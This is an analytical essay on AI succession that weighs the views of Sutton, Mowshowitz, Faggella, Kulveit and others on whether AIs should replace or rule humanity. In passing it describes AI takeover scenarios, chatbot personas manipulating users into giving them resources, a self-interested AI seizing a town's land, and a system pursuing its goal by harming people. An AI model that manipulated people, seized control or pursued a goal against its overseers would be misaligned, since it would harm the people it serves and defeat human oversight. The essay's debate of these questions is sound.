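Mowshowitz spent most of his review of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, on Sutton's claims about language models, many of which baffled him. He was surprisingly mild about succession. He noted that Sutton thinks AI-dominated futures can be good or bad and wants people to choose carefully between them. "I can certainly get behind that," he wrote. But he did not accept that AI dominance is the only option, or that humans will never manage to coordinate. He was challenging Sutton's forecast, not the comparison of AIs to offspring. Clark had also thought the forecast was central to Sutton's Shanghai talk. He placed Sutton among those who think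 AI is inevitable, so people might as well get along with it.

### Three possible successions

How much the preference for humans matters depends on the kind of succession. Human enhancement is a useful comparison, although it would not be AI succession if humans stayed in charge.

| Case | The successors may have no value | People suffer harm without consent | People may prefer their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
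| Gradual human enhancement | Does not apply | Applies if people face pressure to enhance | Has little force if each generation endorses the next |
| Peaceful replacement by conscious, flourishing AIs | Does not apply | Applies to anyone who has not agreed | Applies |
| Violent replacement by AIs that feel nothing | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Almost everyone can condemn a violent AI succession. An impartial observer would see billions of lives lost and nobody left to enjoy anything. Sutton should object too, because he wants change to be voluntary. Mowshowitz's prediction is closest to this case, though he thinks AI could take over without a war. Someone who believed him would have ample reason to try to prevent such a succession, even without any special loyalty to humanity.

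Enhancement looks like an easier case, but people could still lose their freedom to refuse it. One reader of Panickssery's post suggested that most people might come to see having an unenhanced child as abuse. Parents who wanted an unenhanced child would then face the same sort of pressure that opponents of AI succession fear.

Mowshowitz and Sutton's real disagreement is about peaceful succession. Sutton could welcome it as the continuation of intelligence in another form. Mowshowitz could accept that the AIs were happy and wiser than any human, and still think it a loss that they had replaced humanity.

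There is also some reason to doubt that AI successors would be "better". The No Set Gauge post imagines a man who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that provide more of everything visitors say they like, such as greenness and birdsong. Anything the visitors forgot to mention is lost. A reader replied that this was just a bad forest, and described a good one with enormous trees, peaches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. He would be delighted to see it built somewhere, but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth.

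People could likewise welcome flourishing AIs without wanting them to replace humanity. The impartial view favours full replacement only if AIs would get more wellbeing from the space and resources that humans are using. Even then, replacement would be voluntary only if everyone agreed to it, and Panickssery thinks most people would not. If Sutton is serious about this condition, the AIs would have to leave room for anyone who still wanted human grandchildren, and for those grandchildren.

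## Who else defends or opposes AI succession

Many people besides Sutton and Mowshowitz have taken a position on AI succession, and few of them are simply for it or against it. Some of its keenest supporters would be appalled by most of the AIs that might take over. Some people who want humanity to last would still build a replacement if it were dying out. It helps to sort them by what they would accept:

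- Unconditional supporters would accept AI succession whatever the AI is like.
- Conditional supporters would accept it only from an AI that meets certain criteria.
- Fallback supporters would accept it only if humans were dying out anyway.
- Opponents would not accept it at all.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon comes closest to supporting AI succession unconditionally. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which he has said "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". His reasons come from physics. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), quotes his claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and use it up. Verdon wants people to speed this process along, which a machine that feels nothing could do as well as a conscious one.

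Sutton is close to this position because he sets no standard that the AI itself must meet. His conditions are about how the change happens, which he wants to be voluntary. He accepts that the change could go badly.

Mowshowitz opposes AI succession because he would regret humanity's replacement even by wise and happy machines. But his preference for humans doesn't rule out leaving machines behind if humans were going to die out whatever anyone did. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is harsher. He told Lovely, in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thinks this should be a crime.

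Some opponents of AI succession still want humans to change. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) complains that the term hides how many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to take over from the biological species. These people want to become the posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Mowshowitz's hope for more intelligent humans is similar but much milder, because he expects those humans to protect the people he cares about.

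It can be hard to tell from a short statement whether someone supports AI succession. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) According to Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. He may have been, but the post doesn't specify what would happen to humans afterwards, and Larry Page had accused Musk of speciesism in 2015.

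### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, conditionally supports AI succession. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humanity should willingly hand the future to it. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it for Vox in May 2026.

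Faggella told the audience that consciousness, which he sees as the source of experience and moral worth, may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggested that humans may not be the best torch, and that an AI might carry the flame much further and create kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine.

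On this view, a successor must be conscious, or it would carry no flame. It must also be able to spread and enlarge the flame, since otherwise people might as well keep the torch themselves. Faggella also uses the word "potentia", which David Shapiro (2026) tentatively translates as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Shapiro understands Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. He used to hold a similar view but now rejects it.

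Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed at the symposium. He said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing", and that people could still keep it as just a tool. Faggella called him brave and said he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Like Mowshowitz, Carson thinks people have a choice. But if the tool turned out to be conscious, Sutton's objection about slavery would apply, so Carson's option works best if developers avoid building conscious machines.

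Samuel saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI, and concluded that the view is becoming highly influential. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, as Carson's presence shows. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that few people hold such beliefs but those who do occupy "stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

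Conditions like Faggella's are a reason to slow AI development. If most of the AIs that companies could build would feel nothing, a race to build one quickly would probably put out the flame he wants to protect. Preventing that would take an agreement or regulation, since one careless developer could ruin the result for everyone. Robert Wright (2026) interviewed Faggella in January in *AI After Us*, and they discussed which succession scenarios to avoid and how successionism differs from accelerationism.

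Faggella's position differs most from Sutton's on whether people should resist succession. Sutton tells them not to, but Faggella accepts only a worthy successor, which means he has to resist any unworthy one.

Others set their own conditions for accepting AI successors. The astronomer Martin Rees gave Faggella's podcast an interview titled *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks for more than consciousness. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals rather than something like a hive mind, and if they had art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that some of this would come with almost any goal, since even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make them better, though it might have no use for music.

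All these conditions need a test, and nobody has a reliable one for consciousness. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them, though machine consciousness may work differently. Asking the machine is not much help either, because an unworthy successor could charm its interviewers. Kulveit notes that some personas of the chatbot GPT-4o had already persuaded users to give them resources and argue for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be more persuasive.

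Kulveit also accuses successionists of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable and the bold claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Faggella's criteria support only the modest claim, but Sutton's advice not to resist succession depends on something much closer to the bold one.

### Handing control to a benevolent AI

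A related dispute broke out in late 2026 over "handover", the idea that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI that would look after people. This would be AI succession even if every human lived comfortably. Supporters of handover also back succession only under certain conditions, but they judge the AI by how it would treat people, while Faggella judges it by how valuable its own existence would be. An unconscious AI that took excellent care of people could therefore meet their standard but not Faggella's.

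Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a worker at a large AI lab who expected a superintelligent AI to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought superintelligence was now unstoppable, and the only alternative he saw was one he feared more, that everyone might die. He had accepted Sutton's forecast without sharing Sutton's pride in it. Teslo objects that even hopeful futures like this one leave people little room to govern themselves.

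It is hard to know how common this view is. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The figure is rough, since Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before giving it and both writers oppose handover. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports handover, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery similarly objects that much of the AI safety community would prefer a sufficiently aligned AI to humanity's own descendants.

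### A successor as insurance

Panickssery would still help to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly certain. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, develop this fallback into a plan. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are conscious and rational, and collectively have value in themselves.
2. If there is no comparable life elsewhere, their extinction might remove most of the value in the universe.
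3. Something like runaway climate change or an incurable virus could kill everyone.
4. People should therefore prepare successors that would preserve at least part of that value.

The successors would be humanoid robots that learn to imitate human characteristics. People would probably disagree about which characteristics to pass on, and there might be no time for a democratic decision, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm choose. The plan suits a slow disaster. A nuclear war would leave no time to build robots, so people would need to keep some ready in advance.

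Lavazza and Vilaça regard extinction as a loss and want successors only to limit the damage, so their view, unlike Sutton's, is compatible with Mowshowitz's preference for humans. Their view faces a difficulty if AI itself causes the extinction, as Mowshowitz fears, and they offer two answers. A network of artificial successors might stop the rogue AI if enough of them were ready in time. Failing that, the rogue AI could itself be a sort of successor, since humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad.

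*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a published reply, argues that neither answer works. If the friendly network could defeat a rogue superintelligence, it should also have been able to save the humans. In that case people would already have solved AI safety and wouldn't need the insurance. If the network couldn't defeat it, the successors would exist only as long as the rogue AI allowed. The rogue AI might well want the computers they ran on for its own purposes, and so prevent a better successor from replacing it.

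The rogue AI wouldn't be much of an heir either. The reply borrows an example in which people ask a powerful system to cure cancer, and the system gives everyone cancer so that it can run more experiments. People would have designed such a system as a tool, and there is little reason to expect it to feel anything or to care about what humans cared about. This is a strong answer to Lavazza and Vilaça. It also counts against Sutton's broader confidence that intelligence will carry on what matters about humanity, because learning from people doesn't make a machine resemble them.

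The reply accepts that planning for the worst is sensible but doubts that unconscious robots would preserve much. It asks how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote great novels nobody would consciously read. Lavazza and Vilaça allow for successors that are rational but not conscious, partly because these could hand down human knowledge to any aliens who visited. That would preserve something, but a library could do much of this too. The reply suggests treating their argument as a case for making the successors conscious.

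### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit asks why people find successionism attractive, whether or not it is true. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and nobody likes to think of himself as the villain. AI progress also makes people sad about becoming obsolete and afraid of dying, and it clashes with the lesson of recent centuries that technology usually makes life better. Kulveit argues that this distress creates demand for ideas that relieve it, so as people keep recombining old ideas, the ones that bring relief spread. The most successful ones would tell AI workers that they are heroes on the right side of history, and that the future will be good.

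Kulveit thinks successionism is one of the less common justifications for developing AGI, alongside others such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". He groups its ideas into contempt for humanity, respect for AIs, claims of inevitability and the celebration of power. Several of Sutton's premises fit these categories, including his low opinion of the present order and his belief that succession is inevitable. Kulveit quotes Sutton comparing AIs to children: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled."

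None of this refutes Sutton, because a view can be comforting and still be true. His case has to be examined on its merits. Kulveit acknowledges this and puts his arguments against successionism in a separate appendix. He argues there, for example, that humans could become much wiser than they are now, so any decision to hand over to AI should wait for wiser people to make it.

If his explanation is right, and AI workers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, then its popularity among them is poor evidence for it. But that doesn't make their arguments any weaker.

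Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. He thought Kulveit should have answered the successionists' arguments before explaining their psychology. Another reader recalled Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, important insight. Kulveit said he had similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread.

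The explanation applies to both sides, though somewhat differently. Kulveit's main mechanism fits the fear of AI less well, because believing that everyone may soon die brings little relief. But people who try to prevent a catastrophe can see themselves as heroes, and as part of a group that understands what others have missed. Mowshowitz's belief that humans can still choose is also comforting, more so than Sutton's claim that they can't, though Mowshowitz would rightly reply that this doesn't make it false.

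### Sutton's answer to the charge of danger

Part of Sutton's answer to critics like Bengio is in the title of his August 2024 interview with Faggella on The Trajectory, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. If that is right, AI can't take control away. But control comes in degrees. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it depends on who has it and at what level. A farmer with no say over nuclear weapons may still decide what to plant and how to feed her family, and she could lose that control.

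The rest of Sutton's answer is political. In his UCLA lecture of February 2026, he argued that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both cases decentralised cooperation is better than central control based on fear. He had given his reasons in Singapore the year before. According to NUS News, he said many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, and worried that the authorities in charge would abuse their power and become authoritarian. He considers cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", and thinks such control would stifle it. He therefore co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, which will give away all its research so that no country can dominate it.

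Sutton also told the Singapore audience that people should change the world AIs live in, "instead of changing the AI". He said people don't cooperate if they grow up where cooperation isn't rational, and he wants cooperation to be the natural thing for AIs to do.

This makes good behaviour depend on incentives, which is a problem once AIs are much more powerful than people. Suppose an AI gains 3 units a year by trading with a town, but could gain 5 by taking the town's land and electricity. If it cares only about its own gains, it has reason to keep trading only if someone can penalise theft by more than 2 units a year. The town couldn't do that by itself after succession. Other AIs might, but they would need a reason to protect the town. An AI that cared about the townspeople would leave them alone anyway, but its designers would have to change the AI to make it care.

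Sutton's worry about authoritarian control is reasonable, and Mowshowitz shares some of it. But Mowshowitz's argument about competition starts from decentralisation, so Sutton would have to explain what stops that competition from pushing humans out. The owners of the most powerful systems could agree on limits, much as OpenAI proposed to its rivals in November 2026. Such an agreement would be a form of cooperation, but enforcing it against an unwilling company would probably require some of the central authority that Sutton distrusts.
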